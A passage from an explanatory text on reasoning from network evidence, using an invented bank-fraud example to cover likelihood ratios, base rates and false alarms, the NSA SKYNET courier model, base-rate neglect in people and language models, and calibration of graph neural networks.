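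Prediction can also fail in the original population if people change how they form ties. Suppose the bank launches an app for splitting restaurant bills, and the share of honest customers with a link to a known fraudster rises from 1% to 3%. If 30% of fraudsters still have such a link, the likelihood ratio falls from 30 to 10. A system that still uses 30 overstates the evidence threefold, even though nobody's honesty has changed.

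Contagion can even reverse an association. Shalizi and Thomas simulated two groups of people who mostly had friends in their own group. Everyone began with one of two choices, assigned by coin toss, and then repeatedly copied friends chosen at random. Eventually one choice became clearly more common in one group, although group membership had no effect on what anyone preferred. As the copying continued, the association disappeared and then reappeared in the opposite direction.

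If a new way to cheat a bank spreads by word of mouth, and most people's friends share their nationality, one nationality could have a higher fraud rate for a year simply because the trick reached it first. The bank's statistics would be accurate, but they wouldn't justify saying that people of that nationality are inclined to fraud, and the pattern might reverse the following year.

### A district with more fraud and more links

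The bank's ratio of 30 for a recorded link could come partly from where people live. Suppose one district has 100,000 of the million customers but 500 of the 1,000 fraudsters. People there also have more links to known fraudsters, because more fraudsters live nearby and residents share the same few shops and landlords.

| Area | Fraudsters with a link | Others with a link | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
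| The district | 280 of 500 (56%) | 7,960 of 99,500 (8%) | 7 |
| Elsewhere | 20 of 500 (4%) | 2,033 of 899,500 (0.226%) | 18 |
| Whole bank | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 9,993 of 999,000 (1%) | 30 |

The ratio for the whole bank is higher than the ratio in either area because a link is also evidence of where someone lives. About 80% of customers with a link live in the district, compared with 10% of all customers, and customers in the district are nine times as likely to be fraudsters as customers elsewhere. Part of the whole bank's ratio of 30 therefore reflects the customer's address.

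An analyst who knows the address and starts from the district's higher fraud rate should multiply the odds by 7. Multiplying by 30 would count the address twice and overstate the odds by a factor of more than four. Starting from the fraud rate for the whole bank and multiplying the odds by 30 gives the right average for customers with links, but those in the district are about three and a half times as likely to be fraudsters as those elsewhere.

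Even the 7 may partly reflect other shared circumstances, such as living on the same street or having the same employer. The bank could divide its customers into smaller groups, but the groups would soon contain too few fraudsters for a reliable comparison. The ratio of 18 is already based on only 20 fraudsters with links, so the true figure could be anywhere between about 11 and 27 from sampling error alone.

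That range assumes that each fraudster provides separate information, which is unlikely if they work in rings. Ogburn describes how to correct for this with an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would give the same precision. For an average over *n* people, it is

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + *b*/σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the quantity for one person, and *b* is the sum of the covariances between each person and all the others, averaged over people. Suppose the bank's 1,000 fraudsters work in rings of ten, and the correlation between any two members of a ring in whether they have a recorded link is 0.5. Then *b*/σ² is 9 × 0.5 = 4.5, and the 1,000 fraudsters are worth only about 182 independent ones. The margin of error on the 30% of fraudsters with a link grows from about 3 percentage points to about 7.

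### Counting the same connection twice

Dependence also matters within a single customer's file. Suppose a customer has links to two known fraudsters, and each link has a likelihood ratio of 30 by itself. Multiplying the two gives 900. This is correct only if the links are independent among fraudsters and also among honest customers, so that within each group, people who have one of the links are no more likely than others to have the other. The general rule is

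ratio for both links = ratio for link A × ratio for link B among people who have link A

Now suppose the two fraudsters are brothers who share a house. Most people, honest or not, who deal with one brother will also come across the other. If 90% of fraudsters linked to one brother are also linked to the other, and the same is true of 60% of honest customers linked to one brother, the second link multiplies the odds by only 90/60, or 1.5. Together, the two links multiply the odds by 30 × 1.5 = 45, so the figure of 900 is 20 times too high.

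The extra link can add even less evidence. If both records come from the same mistyped phone number, the second adds none, so its factor is 1. An analyst who sees "two links to known fraudsters" on a screen can't tell whether the right figure is 30, 45 or 900 unless the screen also shows how the links are connected.

The same risk arises when a system gathers clues from text. *GraphProfiler* (2026) organises what people have written into a graph of places, jobs, relationships and other facts, and uses it to infer sensitive attributes. Its successful inferences often came from repeated traces rather than direct disclosure. Five posts about the same job are closer to one clue than to five. Because *GraphProfiler* records which text each piece of evidence came from, a reader can at least check for this repetition.

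## Base rates and the share of false alarms

In the bank's records, 300 of the 1,000 fraudsters (30%) and 9,990 of the 999,000 other customers (1%) have a link to a known fraudster. If the bank flags everyone with a link, it flags 10,290 customers, of whom 300 are fraudsters. A flagged customer therefore has a 2.9% chance of being a fraudster.

Bayes' theorem gives the same answer, since multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 999 by 30 gives about 1 to 33. The link makes fraud 29 times as probable as before, but the customer is 97% likely to be honest.

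If a customer's two links are independent, the ratio is 900 and the probability of fraud is 47%. An analyst who treated links to two brothers who share a house as independent would overstate the probability elevenfold, because the ratio for those links is 45 and the probability is only 4.3%.

### Why a good test result can hide this

The share of flagged people who really have the property is the positive predictive value (PPV). It depends on three quantities:

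PPV = (*d* × *p*) / (*d* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the base rate, *d* is the detection rate (the share of fraudsters the bank flags) and *f* is the false-alarm rate (the share of honest customers it flags). For the bank, the share of flagged customers who are fraudsters is 0.0003 / (0.0003 + 0.00999), or 2.9%.

The bank flags 1% of its honest customers, and 97% of its alarms are false. The first figure, the false-alarm rate, is easy to misread as the share of alarms that are false.

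Accuracy is even less informative. The bank's flag correctly classifies 300 fraudsters and 989,010 honest customers, so it is 98.9% accurate, while a system that never flagged anyone would be 99.9% accurate.

Developers often report the area under the curve (AUC) instead. A typical fraud model gives every customer a score, and the bank flags those above some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more fraudsters but also flags more honest customers. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen fraudster scores higher than a randomly chosen honest customer, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

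Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.95, and its scores follow bell curves of equal width in the two groups. A threshold that catches half of the fraudsters would then flag 1% of honest customers. The bank would flag 500 of its 1,000 fraudsters and 9,990 of its 999,000 honest customers, for a PPV of less than 5%. If 10% of customers were fraudsters, the PPV at the same threshold would be about 85%, but the AUC would still be 0.95. AUC is therefore useful for comparing two models on the same customers, but it doesn't measure how likely a flagged customer is to be a fraudster.

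Cazares (2017), in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, gives a similar example for American defence officials. An imaginary air cargo scanner detects 90 of 100 threats and gives a false alarm for 500 of 10,000 harmless items. Its developers would be pleased with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, but the staff would find a threat in only 15% of the boxes it flagged.

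People who get too many false alarms may stop listening. Cazares cites an Iraqi attack on an American warship off Bahrain in 1987, which killed 37 sailors. Somebody had turned off the audible alarm on the ship's radar warning system because the frequent beeping bothered him.

### The NSA's search for couriers

In 2012 the US National Security Agency (NSA) searched phone records from Pakistan for al-Qaeda couriers. Edward Snowden leaked the agency's slides about the project, and The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces them. Starting from the phones of seven known couriers, the NSA looked among about 55 million other people for those who used their phones in similar ways. It deliberately did not trace calls from the known couriers, so its evidence was a resemblance in travel and phone use rather than a connection to a courier. The base rate matters in the same way for both kinds of evidence.

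The analysts used a random forest, a model that combines the results of many decision trees. They left out one courier at a time, trained the model to distinguish the other six from ordinary Pakistanis, and checked whether it could find the one they had left out. For comparison, they used 100,000 randomly chosen phones, which they assumed did not belong to couriers. At a threshold that missed half of the couriers, the false-alarm rate was 0.18%.

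Applied to 55 million phones, that rate gives 99,000 false alarms. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* and other press reports gave this figure in 2016. A flag had a likelihood ratio of about 280, which is very strong evidence. But if there were 1,000 couriers in Pakistan, the model would have flagged 500 of them and 99,000 other people, so only 0.5% of those flagged would have been couriers (the PPV). The slides don't include an estimate of the number of couriers.

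The agency's best result would give far fewer than 99,000 false alarms. When the analysts added more training examples from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", the false-alarm rate fell to 0.008%, which would mean 4,400 false alarms. If there were 1,000 couriers, the PPV would be about 10%.

Both results are based on very few cases. A rate of 0.008% is about eight phones out of 100,000, so given sampling error alone, the number of false alarms in the full population could be anywhere from about 1,900 to 8,700. The detection rate is even less certain. If the model found four of the seven couriers, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 18% to 90%.

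Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, objected that the results would be worthless if the agency had tested the model on the records it was trained on. The slides show that the analysts held out each courier before testing, which partly addresses his objection. They do not show whether the analysts used the same 100,000 random phones for both training and testing. If they did, the real false-alarm rate was probably higher.

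The analysts also ran the model on all 55 million phones and looked at the highest scores. Six of the top 100 phones were already "tasked", meaning that the agency had selected them for surveillance. A random selection of 100 phones would have included an average of 0.13 tasked phones, so the slides describe this as a 46-fold improvement. The other 94 phones might have belonged to undiscovered couriers or to innocent people, and the six tasked phones didn't necessarily belong to couriers either.

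Among phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the highest-scoring one probably belonged to Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief. Nextgov points out that he often reported from conflict areas. A journalist who travels to meet militants may move around much as a courier does.

### Whether the scores chose targets

Some coverage suggested that these errors had been fatal, including Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*. Others replied that the model was an experiment in ranking leads, and that nobody had shown its scores alone decided whom to kill. A courier may also be more useful alive, because he can lead investigators to the people who send him. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt* says it is much more likely that analysts combined such scores with other intelligence.

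This is a good reply to the claim that the NSA had put 99,000 innocent people on a kill list. An agency that investigates only the 500 highest-scoring phones can't wrongly investigate more than 500 people at that stage. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* adds that the slides were old and that the agency might since have improved or abandoned the model.

But we can't tell from the reply how many of those 500 people were couriers, or how much weight analysts gave to a high score. It also matters whether the other intelligence was independent. An analyst who checked a high score against the phone's movements would mostly be reusing data the model had already used. Just Security notes that uncertainty can enter such a process at many points, and that outsiders cannot tell how officials handle it while the drone programme remains secret.

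### Which population to compare with

The bank's figure of 2.9% is based on all of its customers as the reference class, the population to which the customer is assigned. Other reference classes give different percentages, each correct for its own population. In the district with more fraud, the base rate is 0.5%, and 3.4% of customers with a link are fraudsters. Elsewhere the base rate is 0.06%, and about 1% of those with a link are fraudsters.

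One common rule is to choose the narrowest class for which there is enough data. If the analyst knows that the customer lives outside the district, 1% is a better estimate than 2.9%. But the rule leaves open which characteristics to use for narrowing the class, and different choices can give quite different probabilities.

People already under suspicion are another possible reference class. Suppose the bank's investigators have opened files on 2,000 customers because of unusual transactions, and 400 of them are fraudsters, a base rate of 20%. If a link still had a likelihood ratio of 30, it would raise the probability of fraud to 88%.

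However, the ratio may be different among suspects. Perhaps 30% of the fraudsters among them have a link, but so do 10% of the honest ones, because busy traders attract suspicion and also have many contacts. The ratio is then 3, and the probability that a suspect with a link is a fraudster is 43%. If the investigators opened every file because of a link, all 2,000 customers have one, and the link can't raise the probability above 20%. Whoever supplies the starting probability has to know what evidence went into it.

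### Searching a population and checking a suspect

An honest customer has only a 1% chance of being linked to a known fraudster, but a bank that checks all of its honest customers will find 9,990 who are. It would find about as many in a year when none of its customers committed fraud, as long as the known fraudsters were still in its records. Finding linked customers is therefore not, by itself, evidence that any customer is committing fraud.

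The note in the file might read "linked to a known fraudster" in both cases. To interpret it, the analyst needs to know whether the customer was already under suspicion or came to the bank's attention only through the search.

Searching can still be useful if the bank treats a flag as a reason to look further. Cazares adds a second scanner to the cargo example, which examines only the 590 items that set off the first. It detects 88 of the 90 threats among them and gives 20 false alarms, so the PPV rises from 15% to 81%. The second scanner's PPV is this high partly because the first scanner has already raised the share of threats from 1% to 15%.

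A second check with the same error rates would raise the probability for the bank's flagged customers from 2.9% to only about 42%, assuming the check uses different evidence.

### Base-rate neglect

People often give base rates too little weight or ignore them, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. A related mistake is the inverse fallacy, which here would mean reading "30% of fraudsters have this link" as "30% of people with this link are fraudsters".

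*Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) uses a typical test problem. In an imaginary population, 0.01% of people are addicted to heroin. All of the addicts have fresh needle marks, and so do 0.19% of everyone else. The probability that someone with fresh needle marks is an addict is about 5%, which most people find surprisingly low.

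Professionals make these mistakes too. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* cites a study in which 79% of 160 gynaecologists failed a similar question about breast cancer. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* found varying degrees of base-rate neglect among surgeons. In one of its scenarios, a patient has a 5% chance of a broken scaphoid, a small wrist bone. A positive scan raises that chance to only about 15%, although the scan detects 85% of fractures.

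### Natural frequencies

The best-known remedy is to replace percentages with natural frequencies, which are counts from one population, divided step by step into groups. For the bank, they would look like this:

- Of 1,000,000 customers, 1,000 are fraudsters, and 300 of these have a recorded link.
- Of the other 999,000 customers, 9,990 have a recorded link.
- So 300 of the 10,290 customers with a link are fraudsters, or about 29 of every 1,000.

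The counts already include the base rate, so the reader only has to add and divide. Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage tested this in 1995. According to *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*, their participants answered correctly 48% of the time with frequencies and 22% of the time with probabilities.

Later studies mostly found that frequencies helped, though by varying amounts. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) combined 90 results from 30 papers and found a benefit on average. Weber and colleagues report that the averages in the later published version of this analysis were 24% correct with frequencies and 4% with probabilities. In *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*, the figures were 38.8% and 19.7%.

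*Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests* found a larger difference. In one experiment, 37% to 40% of answers were correct with frequencies, compared with 0% to 1.5% with percentages. Participants still rated the two formats about equally useful, so asking analysts which display they prefer may not reveal which one they understand.

The benefit of natural frequencies can also disappear. Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich (2024), in *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers*, ran seven experiments with 4,909 adults. In the first, 599 people in Britain answered a question about a genetic test for diabetes. Only 3.4% answered correctly when the question used probabilities, and 1.0% when it used natural frequencies in their usual wording. Clearer wording, which tied each number to a named group and introduced the false positives with "In addition to those 95 people",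 raised the share of correct answers with natural frequencies to 11.2%.

Most people still answered incorrectly with the clearer wording, but the typical error fell from 53 percentage points with probabilities to about 1 point with frequencies. That drop overstates the improvement, because many people had ignored the test result and repeated the base rate of 1%, which happened to be close to the correct answer of 1.9%. The same mistake at the bank would mean answering 0.1% instead of 2.9%.

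Frequencies written as one number "out of" another are less helpful when the counts don't preserve the base rate. In another of these experiments, 22.7% of people answered correctly when given natural frequencies in the clearer wording. Only 4.3% did so when given equally clear wording with normalised frequencies, which rescale each group separately and so remove the base rate from the counts.

In *The impact of problem domain on Bayesian inferences*, Pighin, Filimon and Tentori (2024) also found low scores. In three studies with 2,238 people, 14% to 17% answered correctly, even though every question used natural frequencies. Offering a list of possible answers didn't help.

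One reason may be that people convert the counts back into percentages. Weber and colleagues gave two problems to 180 German university students, most of them training to teach mathematics. The students solved 36% of the problems stated in frequencies and 20% of those stated in probabilities. But in about half of the frequency problems, they calculated with probabilities anyway. On the heroin question, 61% of those who kept the frequencies were right, compared with 9% of those who converted them. The students chose their own method, so part of this gap may reflect who understood the question.

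Researchers disagree about why frequencies help. Some think the human mind evolved to handle counts, while others think any format works if it clearly shows which groups are parts of which. In *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026) put typical accuracy on Bayesian reasoning problems with frequencies at 20% to 50%. They argue that researchers should pay more attention to how people learn to solve these problems, because training and diagrams also help and some mathematically trained people do well even with probabilities.

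In nearly all of these experiments, people had to calculate the answer themselves. A bank's system can do the calculation for its analysts and display "29 of every 1,000 customers with this kind of link are fraudsters". The experiments give a good reason to do this, but they don't show how well analysts would understand that sentence.

### Do language models neglect base rates?

A language model that writes the analyst's report could make the same mistakes, as early models often did. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi in which GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do. In *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026), Bini, Cong and colleagues asked models from 2023 and 2024 ten classic questions about beliefs, covering several biases. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two correctly, while the newer and larger Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly.

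Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a question about a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. The models estimated the chance that each was the doctor, then learned that one of them had recently performed surgery. Their answers were close to what Bayes' theorem gave from their own estimates.

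This was an easy test of base rates, however, because the models estimated in at least 99% of trials that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery. If no nurses perform surgery, the person who does must be the doctor, whatever the base rate. The models also tended to condemn a person who had reasoned in the same way, and condemned them more strongly than people do. A model might therefore avoid mentioning a base rate about a social group, though the experiments did not test this.

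Newer models still make mistakes when a problem looks unfamiliar. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, tested eight models, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models averaged 96% on textbook probability problems but 59% on 20 counterintuitive ones, where the best scored 84%. Accuracy fell by over 20% when the researchers disguised well-known puzzles, and by 34% when the prompt included a wrong answer with a plausible argument generated by another model. An analyst who tells the model what they suspect could have a similar effect. The problems were not all about base rates, so these scores don't measure how often models neglect them.

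Reasoning before answering can make a model's probabilities much more accurate. In one example from *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), the model Gemma-4-31B-it had to assign probabilities to several hypotheses. It picked the most probable hypothesis without reasoning but got the probabilities wrong, and it calculated them exactly when it reasoned first. For the bank, a model that answers immediately might rank two customers correctly but give both the wrong probability.

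Models can also rely too much on an earlier estimate. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, gave models the records of intensive-care patients as their condition changed. When a model changed its estimate after seeing a previous judgment, the change made the prediction worse more often than better. When the prior risk rose from 10% to 90% and the evidence stayed the same, the models' estimates rose by an average of 26.2 percentage points. This shows that the models used the prior, but not that they used it correctly, because the correct rise depends on the strength of the evidence. By Bayes' theorem, it is 80 points if the evidence is worthless and about 26 if the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 25.

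## Calibrating models that learn from networks

The bank could work out its 2.9% from a few counts. A graph neural network combines hundreds of links and other measures into a single probability that nobody can check by hand. The bank can only check whether about 3% of the many customers given a probability of about 3% turn out to be fraudsters.

Like the money-mule model, such a network repeatedly combines each person's numbers with those of their neighbours, typically by averaging them and applying weights learned from past cases. It then produces a raw score for each possible answer and converts these scores into probabilities.

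How much the averaging helps depends on how alike the neighbours are, whatever made them alike. In a hypothetical town split evenly between Reds and Blues, each person's reading habits give a noisy score that averages +1 among Reds and −1 among Blues. A model averages each person's score with those of ten neighbours. For a Red with nine Red neighbours, the expected result is (1 + 9 − 1)/11, or 0.82. For a Red with six Red neighbours, it is (1 + 6 − 4)/11, or 0.27. Averaging reduces the noise equally in both cases, so the first Red is much easier to tell from a Blue. A model trained on neighbourhoods like the first would be overconfident in neighbourhoods like the second.

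### Expected calibration error and temperature

The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's predictions into bins by confidence, which is the probability the model gives to its chosen answer. They find the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions. Here is an invented example with 1,000 predictions:

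| Average confidence | Predictions | Correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 70% | 10 points | 0.2 × 10 = 2.0 |
| 80% | 300 | 86% | 6 points | 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 |
| 95% | 500 | 93% | 2 points | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 |

The ECE is 4.8 percentage points, usually written as 4.8%. This model is under-confident in the first two bins and over-confident in the third, but the ECE doesn't show the direction of the errors. Researchers can also use the ECE for confidence that a language model states in words.

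The simplest repair is temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by one positive number, the temperature *T*, before converting them into probabilities. With two possible answers, a temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds. A confidence of 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, becomes odds of 4.4 to 1, or 81%. A temperature below 1 makes the model more confident. Developers choose the temperature whose probabilities best fit the known outcomes of cases kept out of training. Scaling changes the model's confidence but not its chosen answer.

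### A temperature for each person

A single temperature can't be right for everyone if some people have more mixed neighbourhoods than others. Tae, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *HoTS*, worked out the correct temperature for each person in a simplified world much like the town. All classes are equally common, the noise follows a bell curve, and the network does one round of averaging. The temperature is

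*T* = σ² / ((1 + *d*·*h̃*) ρ₀)

- σ² is the variance of the noise in one person's score.
- *d* is the number of neighbours.
- *h̃* is local homophily, the share *h* of a person's neighbours who belong to the same class, rescaled so that 0 means random mixing and 1 means that all of them do. With *K* classes, *h̃* = (*Kh* − 1)/(*K* − 1), which is 2*h* − 1 for two classes.
- ρ₀ is the distance between a class's average score and the overall average, which is 1 in the town.

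For someone with nine of ten neighbours in their own class, *h̃* is 0.8 and the bracket is 1 + 10 × 0.8 = 9. With six of ten, *h̃* is 0.2 and the bracket is 3, so the temperature is three times as high. Tripling the temperature takes the cube root of the odds, so 19 to 1 becomes 2.7 to 1. If the two people have the same averaged score and the right confidence for the first is 95%, the right confidence for the second is only 73%.

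With only four similar neighbours, the bracket is −1, so the average points towards the wrong class. Temperature scaling cannot correct this, because no positive temperature changes which class the model chooses.

A person's local homophily depends on the class the model is predicting, so HoTS has to estimate it, using a second, smaller network trained on people whose class is known. Its temperature formula, which is looser than the theoretical one, adds a correction to a base value. The correction grows as the model's probabilities become more concentrated on one answer and shrinks as estimated homophily rises. Three numbers fitted to known cases set the base value, the size of the correction and how strongly homophily affects it.

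Tae and colleagues tested HoTS on 18 benchmarks with two types of graph neural network. Its mean expected calibration error (ECE) was 4.79%, the lowest of the nine correction methods they compared. The mean ECE was 6.04% with a single temperature and 11.43% with no correction.

But homophily contributed very little to this result. A version of HoTS that ignored it and used only the concentration of the probabilities had a mean ECE of 4.83%. When the researchers kept homophily but fixed its effect at the strength the theory predicts, the error was 5.90%, hardly better than with a single temperature. The theory may still be right that homophily matters. Among predictions with similar confidence and similar numbers of links, those for people with higher true homophily were more often correct (correlation 0.38). The difficulty seems to be estimating homophily without knowing the correct answers.

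Three small networks of university web pages, with 183 to 251 pages each, account for nearly three quarters of HoTS's average improvement over a single temperature. On the other 15 benchmarks, the mean error was about 2.8% with HoTS and 3.2% with a single temperature.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Twelve of the 18 benchmarks are networks of research papers, products that people buy together, or web pages. One consists of Reddit posts and one of words from a Wikipedia article. Only four concern people: two networks of co-authors, one of actors mentioned on the same Wikipedia pages, and one of workers on the crowdsourcing site Toloka.

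The Toloka benchmark is the closest to fraud detection, because the model has to predict which workers were banned from a project. HoTS had an error of 3.25% there, compared with 4.22% for a single temperature and 2.04% for the best method.

A citation is also a more reliable record than a phone-mast log. When the researchers added or removed links at random, up to half of the total, the error on one citation network rose only from 2.3% to 3.0%. But they refitted the correction each time using known answers, and a bank's false links are not random if they fall mostly on people with common names. The theory also assumes that classes are equally common, but the bank has one fraudster per thousand customers.

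Methods that work well on citation networks may not work well for detecting fraud. *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* (2026) re-examined a well-known set of Bitcoin transactions. A random forest that did not use the graph beat every published result from a graph neural network, even though the published results came from an easier version of the test.

### Under-confidence and over-confidence

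Most neural networks are over-confident, but *Be Confident! Towards Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks via Confidence Calibration* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) found that graph neural networks tend to be under-confident. A model that reports 80% confidence may be right 90% of the time. *What Makes Graph Neural Networks Miscalibrated?* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) found the same tendency on six of the seven networks it tested the model on. The model was well calibrated on the seventh, a network of physicists.

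Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Under-Confidence in GNNs from the Final Layer*, traced part of the under-confidence to weight decay, a common training penalty that keeps a model's weights small. They proved that weight decay in the last layer acts like a temperature slightly above 1 at every training step, which pulls the probabilities closer together. When they relaxed the penalty in that layer and also moved each case's representation towards the typical member of its predicted class, the ECE fell from 13.5% to 3.4% on a citation network with 20 labelled papers per class. Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, though, because developers also use it in the ordinary neural networks that are over-confident.

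An under-confident model can become over-confident when it moves to new data. In *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, Bahi (2026) derived a formula for this, again in a simplified world with two equally common classes. In one of Bahi's simulated settings, if a model is well calibrated on a network where 80% of links join people of the same class, the formula implies that on a network where only 60% do, it will be right about 69% of the time when it displays 95% confidence. On a network where 90% do, it will be right about 90% of the time when it displays 80% confidence. Noisier information about each person can only make the model over-confident.

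This could happen at the bank if fraudsters learned to avoid paying each other. They would then be linked mostly to honest customers, and a model calibrated on last year's cases would be overconfident. A new temperature would help, but the bank needs recent outcomes to choose it. On five real networks with added noise, Bahi reduced the ECE to between 0.7% and 2.4% by fitting one temperature to the new answers. A method that did not use those answers was unreliable. On a network of Amazon products, it estimated the model's accuracy at 81% when the true figure was 38%, which raised the ECE from 8.5% to 43.2%.

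### Training on equal numbers of fraudsters and others

A fraud model may also display probabilities that are far too high because of how its developers chose the training cases. Developers often balance the classes, for example by discarding most of the honest customers, to keep the model from classifying every customer as honest. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) explains that the model then learns the wrong base rate and overestimates the probability of the rare class.

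Suppose the bank trains a model on all 1,000 fraudsters and 1,000 randomly chosen other customers. About 300 of the fraudsters have a link to a known fraudster, and so do about 10 of the others. In the training data, 300 of the 310 customers with a link are fraudsters, so the model displays a fraud probability of about 97% for customers with a link. Among all the bank's customers with a link, the true figure is 2.9%. For customers without a link, the model displays 41%, and the true figure is 0.07%.

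If the bank knows both base rates, it can correct the figures with one multiplication:

corrected odds = displayed odds × (real prior odds / training prior odds)

The displayed odds are 30 to 1, the real prior odds are 1 to 999 and the training prior odds are 1 to 1. The corrected odds are therefore 30 to 999, a probability of 2.9%. *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026) warns that investigators may read a fraud score as the true likelihood of wrongdoing, so an uncorrected score could easily mislead them.

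The correction assumes that the bank discarded honest customers at random. It doesn't work for SMOTE, a popular technique that invents extra fraudsters by blending the details of real ones, because the blending also changes what a typical fraudster looks like. In a network, deleting customers also deletes their links, so the bank would do better to keep the whole graph and balance only the cases whose answers the model learns from.

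Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, measured how balancing the classes affects calibration on five datasets without networks. In one of them, the common class outnumbered the rare one by 70 to 1, and discarding common cases raised the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.8% to 39.5%. Liu attributes most of this increase to the small number of cases left for training, about 50. But Liu based that conclusion on a comparison with a model that was also trained on balanced classes, so the experiment can't separate the effect of too little data from that of a wrong base rate.

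Researchers disagree about how well recalibration corrects the probabilities of models trained on balanced data. Liu found that it cut the ECE of models trained with SMOTE from 6.1% to about 2%, lower than for models trained without balancing. However, *Tipping the Balance* (2026), a study of clinical risk models, cites earlier work in which standard recalibration couldn't fully correct the overestimates. It is safer to train on the real proportions and lower the threshold for a flag. Like balancing, this catches more fraudsters, but it doesn't change the probabilities.

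### Calibration on average can hide large errors

A model can have a low ECE and still make serious mistakes. Suppose it gives the right probability to the 989,710 customers without a link but displays 97% for the 10,290 with one. Its ECE would be only about 1% because so few customers are linked, yet its figures would be wrong for exactly the customers an analyst is likely to see. The bank should therefore measure calibration separately among the customers it flags. Even then, an average can mislead, since 2.9% is far too high for linked customers outside the district with more fraud.

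Correcting a model's average confidence can make its calibration worse for some groups. *Enhance GNNs with Reliable Confidence Estimation via Adversarial Calibration Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that was under-confident overall on a network of medical papers, but whose most confident predictions were over-confident for the quarter of papers with the most links. The standard corrections raised confidence everywhere, which reduced the overall calibration error but increased it for the well-connected papers. At a bank, the well-connected customers might be landlords or busy traders, who have more chances than most to be linked to a fraudster innocently.

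Confidence figures may also be less reliable for people who differ from their contacts. Hsu and colleagues found that calibration errors were much smaller where a model classified a case and its neighbours the same way, and smaller close to cases the model had trained on. An honest customer whose relatives are fraudsters may therefore get a less reliable figure than one whose relatives are honest.

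### Outcomes for people nobody investigated

All these checks require the bank to know who committed fraud, but it mostly knows this about people it has investigated. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising it for machine learning in 2017. The paper also notes that medical researchers had long studied a similar problem, because doctors give the definitive test only to some patients. The selective labels problem also arises in lending, where a bank never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid.

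Suppose the bank investigates 1,000 of its 10,290 linked customers, choosing those with the strangest transactions, and finds 150 fraudsters. If it calibrates its model on these cases, the model will display 15% for a linked customer, about five times the true figure of 2.9%. If the bank instead counts everyone it didn't investigate as honest, it gets 150 out of 10,290, or 1.5%, which is half the true figure.

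The known outcomes aren't enough to determine which figure is right. Anywhere from none to all of the other 9,290 customers could be fraudsters, so the true rate could be anywhere from 1.5% to 92%. *Hidden Tails* (2026) develops methods for reporting such a range instead of a single figure, and for working out which further outcomes would narrow it most.

A random sample would narrow the range a great deal. If the bank investigated 500 of the remaining customers chosen at random, it would expect to find about eight fraudsters. It could then estimate that 2.9% of all linked customers are fraudsters, with an error range of about 2.1% to 4.3%. But it would also have investigated about 492 honest people.

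### Prediction sets and abstention

Some systems report a set of possible answers instead of a probability. Conformal prediction builds these sets so that they contain the true answer at least as often as a chosen target, say 90% of the time. As Baghershahi, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *GRAPHLCP*, the method doesn't need the model's probabilities to be right. A simple version has four steps:

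1. Keep some cases with known answers out of training.
2. Give each of them a misfit score, for example 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true answer.
3. Find the cut-off that about 90% of these scores don't exceed.
4. For a new person, include every answer whose misfit score is no higher than the cut-off.

If the set contains both "honest" and "fraudster", it doesn't indicate which label applies. A higher target generally produces larger sets, which are less informative.

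The guarantee is weaker than it sounds when one answer is rare. A system that gave every customer the set "honest" would be right for 99.9% of them but miss every fraudster. The bank could require 90% coverage separately for fraudsters and honest customers, but the result can be even worse. Suppose the model uses only whether a customer has a link, and correctly gives a fraud probability of 2.9% to customers with a link and 0.07% to those without. Customers without a link then get both answers, because 70% of fraudsters have no link. Customers with a link get only "fraudster", because they make up just 1% of honest customers, and mislabelling them still leaves coverage of honest customers above 90%. Both requirements are met, but 97% of the customers labelled only "fraudster" are honest.

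The guarantee also requires the new cases to resemble the held-back cases, as they do when researchers split one fixed network at random. It may fail for customers who join later, or if the held-back cases are all people the bank chose to investigate.

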